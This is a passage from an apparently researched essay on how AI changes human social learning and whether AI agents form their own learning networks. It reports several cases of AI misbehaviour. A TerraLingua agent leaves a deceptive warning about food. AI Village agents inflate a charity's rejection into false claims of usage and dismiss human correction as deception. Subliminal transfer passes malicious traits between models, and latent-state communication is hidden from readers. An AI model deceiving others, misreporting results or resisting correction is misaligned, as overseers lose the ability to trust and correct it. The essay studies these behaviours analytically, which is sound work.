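| No AI | 7 | 1 | 6.4 | +0.49 |
| Substitute | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | +0.24 |
| Complement | 5.6 | 0.95 | 5.1 | +1.51 |

Among people with the same teacher, those who use AI as a substitute come closest to the teacher's level on average. They look the most skilled, so others adopt their way of using AI. But the best of 1,000 such learners is only about 3.5 above their average, which is just 0.24 above the teacher. People who use AI as a complement have a lower average, but the best of them is about 6.6 above it and beats the teacher by 1.51. The next generation learns from whoever is best, so the complement users eventually overtake the substitute users.

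In the paper's simulations, which used an easier skill and began with 10% of people using AI, this took 18 generations. In the table's example, it would take only three if everyone started using AI at once. A generation here is one round of learning, which could be a year's intake of students.

Substitution can sometimes help in this model, because it halves both parts of the formula and so halves the change in skill, whether the skill is improving or declining. In a group of only 300, average skill falls by about 0.72 per generation without AI and by about 0.36 with substitution. People who rely on AI to practise a declining craft could therefore slow its loss, although complement use would turn the decline into a gain of about 0.37. If a skill is so hard that α/β is above about 11 in a group of 1,000, substitution would do better than complement use, because accurate copying would matter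 more than variety.

If everyone can learn from everyone else, using AI as a substitute becomes dominant because its benefits are immediate. Using AI as a complement could prevail when the simulated population was divided into groups whose members learned how to use AI mostly from one another, at least about 85% to 90% of the time. Groups that used AI as a complement then had time to outperform the others before substitution spread to them. Partial separation also helped the groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

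The paper assumes its percentages and uses starting values that make the simulation sensitive to AI use. It also notes that people might get through rounds of learning faster with AI. In the example above, substitution users would gain more than complement users (about 1.7 against 1.5) if they completed seven rounds in the time complement users took for one.

### Whether people are contributing less

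Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, offers a test of the idea that private AI advice reduces public knowledge. Its users have largely stopped asking. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these figures from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
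| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions fell by 47% in the nearly nine years before ChatGPT appeared, and then by 99% in less than four years. If the earlier rate of decline had continued, programmers would have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The real fall may be steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions and moderators have had longer to delete the old ones.

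Strict moderation helps explain Stack Overflow's slow decline before ChatGPT, and may have made people quicker to leave once they had an alternative. 虎嗅网's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that moderation became strict from 2014 and that nearly half of new users had their questions closed or marked down. The timing is also consistent with AI having a large effect. In the surveys reviewed in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and others as strong evidence that people posted less because they were asking AI instead.

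The most knowledgeable people also seem to be leaving online communities. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), University of Auckland researcher Kenny Ching followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. Losing them could matter more than losing beginners' questions, many of which somebody had probably answered before.

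The company's senior vice-president of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), says predictions that knowledge is disappearing confuse a change in how people find knowledge with its loss. The old answers are still there. But when a programmer solves a new problem in a private chat, other programmers cannot read or correct the solution. The AI company may keep a record of the chat and train its next model on it, but the knowledge then reaches other people only through the model.

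A similar change may be happening at Wikipedia. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study, which two of them co-wrote, that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. A general loss of interest in Wikipedia would affect all subjects, so comparing subjects helps to separate it from the effect of AI. 虎嗅网 reports that human visits to Wikipedia were still declining in 2026.

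These findings support the assumption that people share less in public when they can get private answers from AI. They do not show that programmers know less than before, since someone can learn a great deal from a chatbot without posting it.

### Whether people learn less with AI

Stronger evidence on learning comes from experiments that take the AI away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report trials with 1,222 people, some of whom had AI help with tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. Those people did better while they had the help, but when they lost it after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

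The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the AI help probably caused the difference. But the finding is only a first step towards the loss of skill in Collins and colleagues' simulation, where the damage grows with every use. The experiment gave people only ten minutes of help, so it cannot show whether daily use has a larger effect, or whether people recover after an hour of working alone.

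Evidence from schools and universities suggests that how people use AI affects how much they learn. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, found strong causal evidence in 52 of the 1,686 papers in its collection. Students seemed to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it do the work, although neither use consistently helped or harmed them.

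One study in the review compared written maths problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph-based problems, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students on an American maths platform spent less time practising the written problems than the graph problems. They also did relatively worse on written problems in supervised tests, where it was harder to use AI. This fits Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that people put less effort into learning when AI can supply the answer. A general decline in students' interest in maths is unlikely to explain the results, since it would be expected to affect both kinds of problem.

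In two of the studies that Walker and colleagues reviewed, however, American college students who used general chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI. In one of these studies, students who had AI draft their essays wrote better ones while they had access to it, but the advantage vanished when they wrote alone. This resembles the distinction between complement and substitute use. But students who ask for explanations may be more motivated than students who ask for a draft, so how they used AI may not have caused the difference.

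Some of the gains lasted between three days and a week. The review has no evidence on whether AI improves learning over longer periods, and several studies found that AI tutors and hints worked no better than ordinary materials. More optimistic summaries of the research may not be reliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in studies combining earlier results on AI in education.

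### Whether people can tell when AI is wrong

In Collins and colleagues' simulation, people benefited from AI when they could recognise its mistakes. Someone who always recognised them would do at least as well as the AI, and at least as well as she would alone. Real people usually fall short of this.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. The same team's 2024 review, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern.

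Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result was too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. They found that only 10 of the 74 studies behind that result told participants the correct answers after their decisions. A typical study lasted one session, with about 30 decisions and no practice.

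When people saw the AI's explanations and were then shown the correct answers, they tended to do better with the AI than either the person or the AI did alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations, though the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. When they saw explanations but not the correct answers, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, and this result was much clearer. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing unless people have learned how often the AI is wrong.

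None of the 74 studies gave correct answers to some participants and withheld them from others, so the difference could have another cause. It is also unclear whether the result holds for chatbots. Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Stefan Herzog, who points out that a chatbot cannot give independent feedback on its own mistakes. He also warns that people who delegate mental work to AI may lose skills over time.

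The reanalysis therefore somewhat supports the assumption that people can learn to check AI, provided they find out what the right answer was. Programmers usually find out much sooner than farmers. But learning when to trust an AI system is different from learning the task itself. A farmer could become an excellent judge of when to follow the app and still be unable to diagnose a plant or teach anyone else to do it.

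### Whether AI makes people's ideas more alike

Experiments support the assumption that AI reduces variety. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which found that generative AI made individuals more creative but made the group's work less diverse. A 2025 study by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch found that ChatGPT reduced the diversity of ideas in brainstorming. Both findings are consistent with the model, in which AI improves the average result but narrows the range.

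Using AI need not make people's ideas more alike. Wan and Kalman reported in 2025 that people's ideas became more diverse when they worked with AI systems given different personas. Ideas may converge partly because everyone consults the same system in the same way. If so, people could keep more variety by using different systems or by writing down their own ideas before they ask.

These studies measure variety over a short period, mostly in creative tasks. The 18-generation result depends on figures such as a 50% cut in variety from substitution and only a 5% cut from complement use, which the studies do not establish. The studies also do not measure whether less variety leads to fewer discoveries. Similar essays may do little harm, but in a field such as farming, progress can depend on somebody trying something unusual, like the farmer who gave her seed a shorter soak because the soil was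 cold. If all her neighbours followed the app's instructions exactly, they would be less likely to find such an improvement.

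## Whether AI systems are forming learning networks of their own

Farmers who all follow the same app may stop improving on one another's methods, but this alone does not create a second stock of knowledge. For that, AI systems would have to learn from one another. A group of AI systems has separated from the human network in some field if it meets four conditions:

1. The systems keep what they discover, so that it outlasts the task or agent that produced it.
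2. Other AI systems learn it from them.
3. Later systems improve on it over repeated rounds.
4. People do not read the resulting stock of knowledge or add to it.

The first three conditions describe a simple form of cumulative culture, which even pigeons have. The fourth makes that culture separate from human culture. Company secrets don't meet the fourth condition as long as employees study them, but files that people could read and never open do, until someone starts reading them.

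### Learners that watch their predecessors

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learners could accumulate skill without anyone programming them to imitate. The agents had to learn a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals on a small grid in an unknown order, or find a short route between cities whose positions they could not fully see. A new agent could at first watch the best agent of the previous generation, but it saw that agent less and less often and by the end had to manage alone. Agents earned points only for doing the task, so copying raised their score only when it helped them do it.

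In one version, every generation started training with random weights. In the other, the weights stayed fixed and agents learned by updating a short-term memory. Chains of agents generally did better than a single control agent with as much experience as all the generations combined. On the digit task in the first version, a chain needed only one handover to outperform a single agent trained for as long as five generations. The fixed-weight test on city routes lacks a fair comparison because the single agent failed to learn the task.

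The long-lived agents seem to have become stuck in habits they formed early in training. Erasing part of an agent's network during training also helped, and combining this with learning from a predecessor helped most. So some of the benefit of generations came from starting afresh. Even so, the result counts against Rohin Shah's view that AI systems would have little use for successors because they don't have to age or die.

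In the fixed-weight version, agents trained alongside a demonstrator that already knew the answers, and its accuracy also affected the results. Agents came to rely on a demonstrator that was too accurate, and later generations improved less, while agents with one that was too erratic never learned to learn from others.

These agents met the first three conditions, but only on small tasks with a clear score, and the researchers selected the best agent of each generation as the teacher. The agents accumulated a list of digits or a route across a grid, which anyone watching them could have written down.

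### Agents that read one another's records

Language model agents can share much more than a route, because they can read full accounts of what other agents tried. In *SAGE*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured whether this helps. In the social condition, five agents, each based on a model from a different company, could read records of everyone's earlier attempts. In the solitary condition, an agent could read only its own records but made five times as many attempts, matching the total for the group of five. An agent would do better in the social condition only if it learned more from the others than from extra practice.

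On a machine-learning research task, no agent clearly benefited from the records of other agents. In DrugWars, a trading game with changing prices, these records helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 but harmed Kimi K2.5, which had done best alone. Pan and colleagues suggest that agents gain when the records contain strategies they would not have tried, and do worse when they cannot tell good strategies from bad ones.

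The third task was the board game Splendor, in which DeepSeek's agent did well against an agent based on ByteDance's Doubao. The researchers then replaced the model behind the Doubao agent but left the name and the public records unchanged. DeepSeek's advantage shrank, which suggests it had learned something about how this particular opponent played. The test covered only one pair of agents, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

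In another round of DrugWars, Pan and colleagues varied what the agents could see. The scores below are averages over the five agents:

| What agents could see from earlier rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.2 |
| A written summary | 33.0 |
| Every agent's full record | 38.6 |
| Rankings and scores only | 43.4 |
| The previous winner's full record | 55.4 |

On average, agents did better with one good example than with the full records, much as people made better paper planes after seeing one predecessor's work than after seeing several. Summaries may have left out details an agent needed to carry out a strategy. But results varied widely. DeepSeek's agent scored 8.7 with full records and 15.5 with none, although it had benefited from other agents' records in the main comparison. The ranking of the five methods is therefore tentative.

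*SAGE* is good evidence that some agents can improve by learning from one another. The researchers decided what each agent could read, and all of it was in ordinary language, so this is not a case of AI systems separating from human learning networks.

### Texts that outlast their writers

In *TerraLingua*, agents chose what to record. Each run began with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, where they had to find food to survive. An agent lived for at most 100 steps and could carry only a short private note from one step to the next. It could also leave texts on the grid for others to read, edit, carry away or destroy. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps.

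Some texts developed over many agents' lifetimes. In one run, greetings and offers to collaborate led to a protocol for sharing energy, then to a master plan that also drew on other agents' maps of food. In the main version, the longest line of descent in a run averaged 175 texts.

The most informative control was a version in which agents could write texts but could not see any:

| | Agents could read the texts | Agents could not read them |
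|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run, in steps | 1,671 | 2,251 |
| Texts written per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Complexity of the texts (combined score) | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Share of texts rated highly novel | 0.21% | 0.12% |

Access to the texts changed what agents wrote and was associated with more cooperation and less aggression. But populations without access lasted longer, perhaps because agents had less to think about. The complexity score measures features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, so it does not show that later texts were more useful than earlier ones. The experiment therefore meets the first two conditions more clearly than the third.

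It is also uncertain which texts influenced which, because a language model made those judgments and could have mistaken resemblance for influence. The agents had learned about protocols and plans from human writing, so two of them could write similar documents independently. Not all the texts were reliable. One agent left a warning that food was scarce in the south, after reasoning that this would keep others away and give it a clear path.

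Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, made it harder for agents to preserve anything. Three agents shared a text store and could message one another, but they remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. The letters in each stored text gradually became garbled, and the system deleted the text after about 16 cycles. The agents' only instructions were to be curious and creative, to explore and play, and to continue their work.

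In ten runs of 100 cycles, the agents produced between 75,000 and 149,000 words per run, about the length of a novel. They invented names and places, and kept some in use for much longer than 16 cycles by rereading old texts and writing new ones. To test whether this was more than chance repetition, Jones and Hauert divided each run's output into short passages and compared their order with 100 random orders. In all ten runs, related passages recurred with more structure than chance would explain, even across gaps longer than the system kept texts.

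The agents kept things and learned them from one another. But an invented name that survives for 90 cycles has not improved, just as a first name does not improve by becoming popular. Also, the store decayed in all of Jones and Hauert's runs, so they could not tell whether the threat of losing the texts caused the agents to keep rewriting them.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social platform that opened in January 2026, gave AI agents a much larger audience. Agents post, comment and vote there, and people can read along. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's first two weeks.

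The researchers first tested whether agents learned from votes by checking whether an agent's next posts resembled its popular posts more than its unpopular ones. The next posts did not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. The researchers then compared each agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. Its later posts moved no closer to the one it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

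The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed. Li and colleagues conclude that the platform had no shared memory.

Their first two tests measured the general content and wording of posts, so they would miss an agent that picked up one useful trick from another but kept writing about the same subjects. Two weeks is also a short time for a culture to develop, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covered 40 days and found little more interaction. In that study, 91% of authors never returned to their own discussions, and only 3.3% of interactions ran both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

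The design of the software explains much of this. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes them at intervals and has them fetch a checklist from the platform. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examined the program and found that it saves what an agent reads on Moltbook only if the agent explicitly writes it down. A typical post also made up less than 1% of the text given to the agent, and most of the rest was instructions and descriptions of tools. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents changed their behaviour as soon as the platform changed its checklist, but ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step on the list.

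Agents on Moltbook therefore learned more from the people who ran the platform than from one another. But this could change quickly, because developers could make agents save useful posts by default.

*When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) takes a more favourable view of such communities. In its main example, an agent found a security flaw in a shared skill file, which contains written instructions that agents can install to gain an ability, and published a warning. Within a day another agent had built a tool to check for the problem, and others criticised and improved the approach. This case would meet the first three conditions if agents went on using the improved tool, but the posts do not show that they did. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* also questions whether earlier claims of peer learning on Moltbook identified the right cause. People could also read the warning, and human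 programmers could use the fix.

Agents with permanent storage may be better able to learn from one another. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a review of research on groups of agents, describes an experiment called Agents of Chaos, in which six agents each had a computer and permanent storage. The agents passed on know-how and influenced one another's behaviour.

### AI Village

AI Village, which the research group AI Digest started, has given agents lasting memories for more than a year. It began with four agents working two hours a day and later had 27 working eight hours a day, on goals such as raising money for charity or opening online shops. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes what she saw as an outside observer.

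After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. The next session starts from this summary. This process tends to preserve conclusions but lose the doubts and reasoning behind them. An agent may read that it checked a document thoroughly and have no way to know how thorough the check was.

Other agents can then build on the error. During a project to reduce poverty, the agents offered charities a web page that checked whether people qualified for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and repeated that claim in later messages. By the end, they were claiming that Heifer used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

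The agents also wrote guides for newcomers and lists of lessons, but then failed to show new agents the guides and learned the same lessons again. Even after they could search the Village's history, they rarely did. They easily met the first condition but often failed the second. The third is doubtful too, because what they did pass on sometimes got worse.

The Village does not meet the fourth condition, because people read its records and correct mistakes. But the agents did not always accept correction. They once spent a day searching for a document that did not exist, and when people told them so, they treated the message as an attempt at deception. An agent later wrote in the Village's history that the agents had chosen to trust their shared experience over what those in authority told them. An agent network could therefore become harder to correct even while people can still read its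 records.

Kozobarich's observations have no control group, and people are more likely to remember strange episodes than routine successes. More reliable models would also make fewer of these errors. But in an experiment she describes, researchers deliberately produced a similar effect. They exposed agents to group discussions in which others gave persuasive but false evidence, and the agents later recalled the false claims as facts.

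### Traits hidden in meaningless data

People could read everything the agents exchanged in these cases, but that may not always be enough to tell what one agent has picked up from another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait.

Researchers gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on those lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the lists contained no words. Harmful traits passed on in the same way. When the teacher was a model that had learned to give malicious answers, its student gave such answers almost 10% of the time, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations,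 such as 666.

The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model, or nearly the same one. Giving the teacher a trait shifts its weights slightly, which affects everything it produces, including its choice of numbers. Because the student started from that same model, training it to reproduce those numbers shifts its weights in a similar direction and gives it some of the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a small enough step of this training cannot move the student away from the teacher. The same numbers don't have this effect on a different model because its weights are arranged differently.

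The researchers transferred a skill as well as a preference for owls. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a second network, with the same starting weights, to match some of the first network's outputs on images of random noise, using only outputs that were not used for recognising digits. The second network recognised more than half of the digits in a standard test, although it had never trained on a picture of a digit.

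Later work suggests that this transfer is easily disrupted. Simon Schrodi and colleagues reported in 2025 that it depended mainly on a few points in the data where a teacher with a different trait would have chosen differently. Leaving these points out of the training mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts alone usually suppressed it.

Hidden transfer could meet the second condition without people noticing, because reading the training data would not reveal what the student had learned. It has not yet met the third, since researchers have shown one model taking on another's traits but not a series of models improving on those traits. Developers still choose which models to train on which data. They can prevent the known form of the effect by using a teacher and a student with different origins.

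### Exchanging internal states

AI systems can also communicate by sending one another their internal states, which are lists of numbers, instead of words. Each word a model writes conveys only a small part of the information in these numbers, so sending them directly could save time and preserve more detail.

In 2025, Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li paused one model partway through its calculation, combined its numbers with those of a second model, and let the first model continue. This improved results by up to 27% compared with exchanging words, and took less than a quarter of the computation. That year, Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained a converter that translates one model's stored calculations into a form another model can use. Models linked this way were about 3% to 5% more accurate on average than models that exchanged text, and worked about twice as fast.

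These gains give developers a practical reason to let agents communicate in a form that people cannot read. However, the numbers in such experiments last for only one task, so they do not add to any stock of knowledge. They would if developers saved them and later agents built on them, like the compressed notes in the invented seed works.

Even then, people might gain access to the stock. Lisa Schut's team extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero's network and taught them to grandmasters, but this took specialists considerable effort, and they recovered only selected concepts. Developers could make the task easier by requiring agents to also write down their important findings in words, though nobody could be sure the written version was complete.

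### Model collapse

A network of AI systems that learned only from one another could also lose knowledge. Developers train models on text from the web, and more and more of that text is written by other models. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) trained language models on Moltbook posts and compared them with models trained on the same amount of human writing. If each model learns mainly from the previous model's output, rare information tends to disappear first, a process researchers call model collapse.

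Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare disease of beans. A model learns this frequency exactly, then writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

If that happens, the successor never learns about the disease, and no later model can recover it from the successor's output. Common facts are much less likely to be lost. A disease that appears in one text in 100 would be absent from a set of 1,000 texts only about once in 23,000 tries.

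Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by its predecessor. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original articles in the training data for every generation, the models deteriorated much less.

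Developers rarely throw away all their earlier data, so the experiment is harsher than ordinary practice. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. For a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship, they worked out how the error grows. If E is the first model's error, then after n generations it is:

replacing old data: n × E

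adding to old data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations, the error is ten times its original size if new data replaces the old, and about 1.5 times if new data is added to the old. When data is added, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original size, however many generations follow. The team found the same pattern in experiments with language models and image generators.

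Keeping old data preserves a network's existing knowledge, but the network needs new information or a way to recognise good answers to learn more. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could train on other models' output without collapsing if a checker, even an imperfect one, removed poor examples. But the checker must keep rare, correct answers, because removing anything unusual would cause the same loss.

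Model collapse is therefore a danger for a network that is cut off from the world, but not necessarily for one that is cut off only from people. AI agents that ran their own farms or laboratories would get new data from every harvest and experiment, so they could keep learning even if no person ever read their results.

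## What each outcome would mean for human influence over the future

If AI systems can keep learning without anyone reading their results, people may lose their say in what those systems study next. Influence also depends on who can spot mistakes and who controls money, land and governments. Any loss of influence matters more if people cannot reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegating decisions is not enough, because people who delegate can often still change the rules.

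### Influence when people and AI systems work together

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks people have lived with superintelligence for thousands of years. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gives corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because each can do things that no individual can. He wants AI to extend relationships between people. He thinks AI systems that engineers build apart from people are dangerous, because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable, and less useful, because they play no part in how people work.

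Weyl's example is Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing. Nobody could teach every worker on a production line everything about making a car, but workers who received well-chosen information about the whole process found ways to improve their own part of it. An AI system could do something similar for bean farmers by telling each farmer which of her neighbours' results mattered for her own field. The farmers would keep making discoveries and would notice if the advice was wrong. However, people can contribute to a powerful organisation and still have little control over it. A worker who improved one step on the line did not decide which cars the company built.

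In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in Science, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also expect powerful AI to be social. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers had rewarded these models only for correct answers, yet the models began to write something like a debate, questioning and correcting their reasoning from different points of view. When the researchers encouraged this pattern, the models did better on hard problems. The essay predicts that future advances will come from large societies of people and AI agents, not from one giant mind.

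To keep power in check, Evans and colleagues recommend institutions with clearly defined roles. A court can function whoever the judge and jurors are, because everyone knows what each role requires. Governments would have their own AI systems to check those of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's system might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. People would fill some of the roles, which could help them catch errors, but less so if the two systems were copies of one model with the same blind spots.

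The network scientist Petter Holme admires the team's research but finds the argument hollow. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he objects that groups can also make their members stupider. He cites the diminishing returns of academic research as a sign that collective intelligence does not keep growing with the size of the group. If collective intelligence and collective stupidity now roughly cancel out, agents that learned from people may soon get stuck where people are stuck. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in the technology, and the three people who wrote the essay he criticizes all work at Google.

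The proofs of 2026 are evidence against the idea that AI systems must get stuck where people do, at least in mathematics. Holme's warning about analogies with human society is harder to answer. A corrupt judge can lose her career and go to prison, but it is unclear what would deter an agent that its owner can copy or replace.

Of the three outcomes, joining gives people the best chance of recovering from a failure, since they can still use and teach what the AI systems discovered. But joining does not guarantee that people will share power equally. A company that owned the strongest systems could decide which crop diseases those systems worked on, even if it explained every result.

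### Institutions that no longer need people

Displacement could weaken people's influence even if no AI system tried to take power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued this in 2025 and called the process gradual disempowerment. They think institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in culture. If AI systems could do almost all of this better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people.

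David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because those states needed them. Educated people with political rights made economies more productive and armies stronger. Duvenaud fears that governments would come to see people without work as a burden and their protests as a threat.

The argument about culture is similar. Some beliefs and practices spread even though they harm the people who adopt them. But a practice that ruined a community tended to disappear with it, which *Memetic Capture* calls a weak but real guardrail. Ideas that spread among AI agents would not have this limit, because the agents could keep working whatever happened to people. AI systems could also produce and test new ideas much faster than people could find out which were harmful.

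*Memetic Capture* distinguishes three things AI systems could take over: making culture, choosing what reaches an audience, and talking with people as they work out what they value. The last is closest to social learning. For example, a farmer who asks a chatbot whether to sell her land may never hear how her cousin came to regret selling his.

The paper's main case is Sydney, a moody and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney, and what they wrote was likely to end up in the training text of later models. Researchers then found it easy to get other companies' models to behave the same way. So behaviour may be able to spread from one AI system to others through public text. But people provoked the character and publicised it, so this is weak evidence that culture can develop without them.

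*Memetic Capture* also argues that cultural displacement is hard to notice. People notice when they lose a job, but culture shapes what they want, so they may not feel a change in culture as a loss. This is possible but hard to test, because the claim fits equally well whether people are content or unhappy.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. However, among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion were rated more favourably than average. Some people who sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". So people may like advice that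 undermines their judgement, though some notice afterwards. Because the study looked at single conversations, it cannot show how a whole culture is changing.

### Owning an economy without controlling it

People might own the AI systems that replaced them and still find it increasingly hard to get what they wanted from the economy. Duvenaud compares these owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth went to other people.

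Duvenaud expects life to be comfortable at first, as goods and services become cheaper. The danger would come later, when the machine economy grew until land or energy became scarce. A government might then ask why one family should keep an acre that could support millions of artificial minds. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep a small share of the income forever. His comparison with aristocrats is also imperfect, since most of them did not own the factories, whereas the owners of AI companies would own the new source of wealth.

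*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection in more detail. If AI systems earn no wages, as Grace expects, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50%. People would still shape culture as its paying audience, even if AI systems produced most of it, and would tend to copy those who were visibly doing well. The essay accepts that most people could lose power to a small number of owners and officials. It argues that this outcome and a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals are each about ten times as likely as everyone losing power.

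Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its users want, could also improve human judgement. It could warn a president or a shareholder that a decision would make them lose control, and it could help rivals reach an agreement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned system could be a serious mistake.

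Kulveit replies in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and states would have AI systems too, and could afford stronger ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces human lawyers, and she might outwit them. A cheap AI assistant would probably lose to the best system the company could buy. The company's agents could also work together closely, while citizens' agents would represent people who wanted different things. Kulveit thinks that personal AI systems would help somewhat, but that people also need a state committed to protecting their power.

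Much depends on how costly it is to keep people in charge. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One lets AI systems make every decision and grows by 10% a year. The other waits for people to approve its plans and grows more slowly:

| Yearly growth of the company that waits | Its share of the two companies' combined size after 50 years |
|---|---|
| 9% | 39% |
| 8% | 29% |
| 5% | 9% |

A company that waits for human approval remains important for generations if waiting lowers its growth rate by one percentage point, but almost disappears if waiting lowers it by five. A law requiring every company to wait would remove the disadvantage within one country, but not against foreign competitors.

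People may also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He expects protests, political movements and differences between countries to change the path of AI, and perhaps reverse it. In a small example from mathematics, OpenAI offered money after mathematicians objected to how it was releasing AI proofs (Euronews, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026). But OpenAI still needed mathematicians to understand and accept its results. By Kulveit's argument, people whom no company or government needs would find it harder to get a response.

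Recovery from displacement could be slow. Books would survive, but tacit knowledge would disappear as the last people who had it retired. The Polar Inuit relearned how to make kayaks only because another group still made them. If displacement happened everywhere, there would be no such group to learn from.

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They can still go where they want, as long as the satellites work. It is more dangerous to lose the skills people need to judge advice from AI systems, run institutions or survive when the systems fail.

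### Whether a stock that people cannot read would be decisive

If the network were separate, people would have little influence over what the agents discovered. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) imagines a society of agents living in a virtual world on faster and faster computers. The agents would see progress happen at a normal pace, but people outside would soon be unable to recognise it as a growth in intelligence. They could judge the agents' knowledge only by its results, so they would find a mistake in the agents' theory of bean disease only after a crop had failed.

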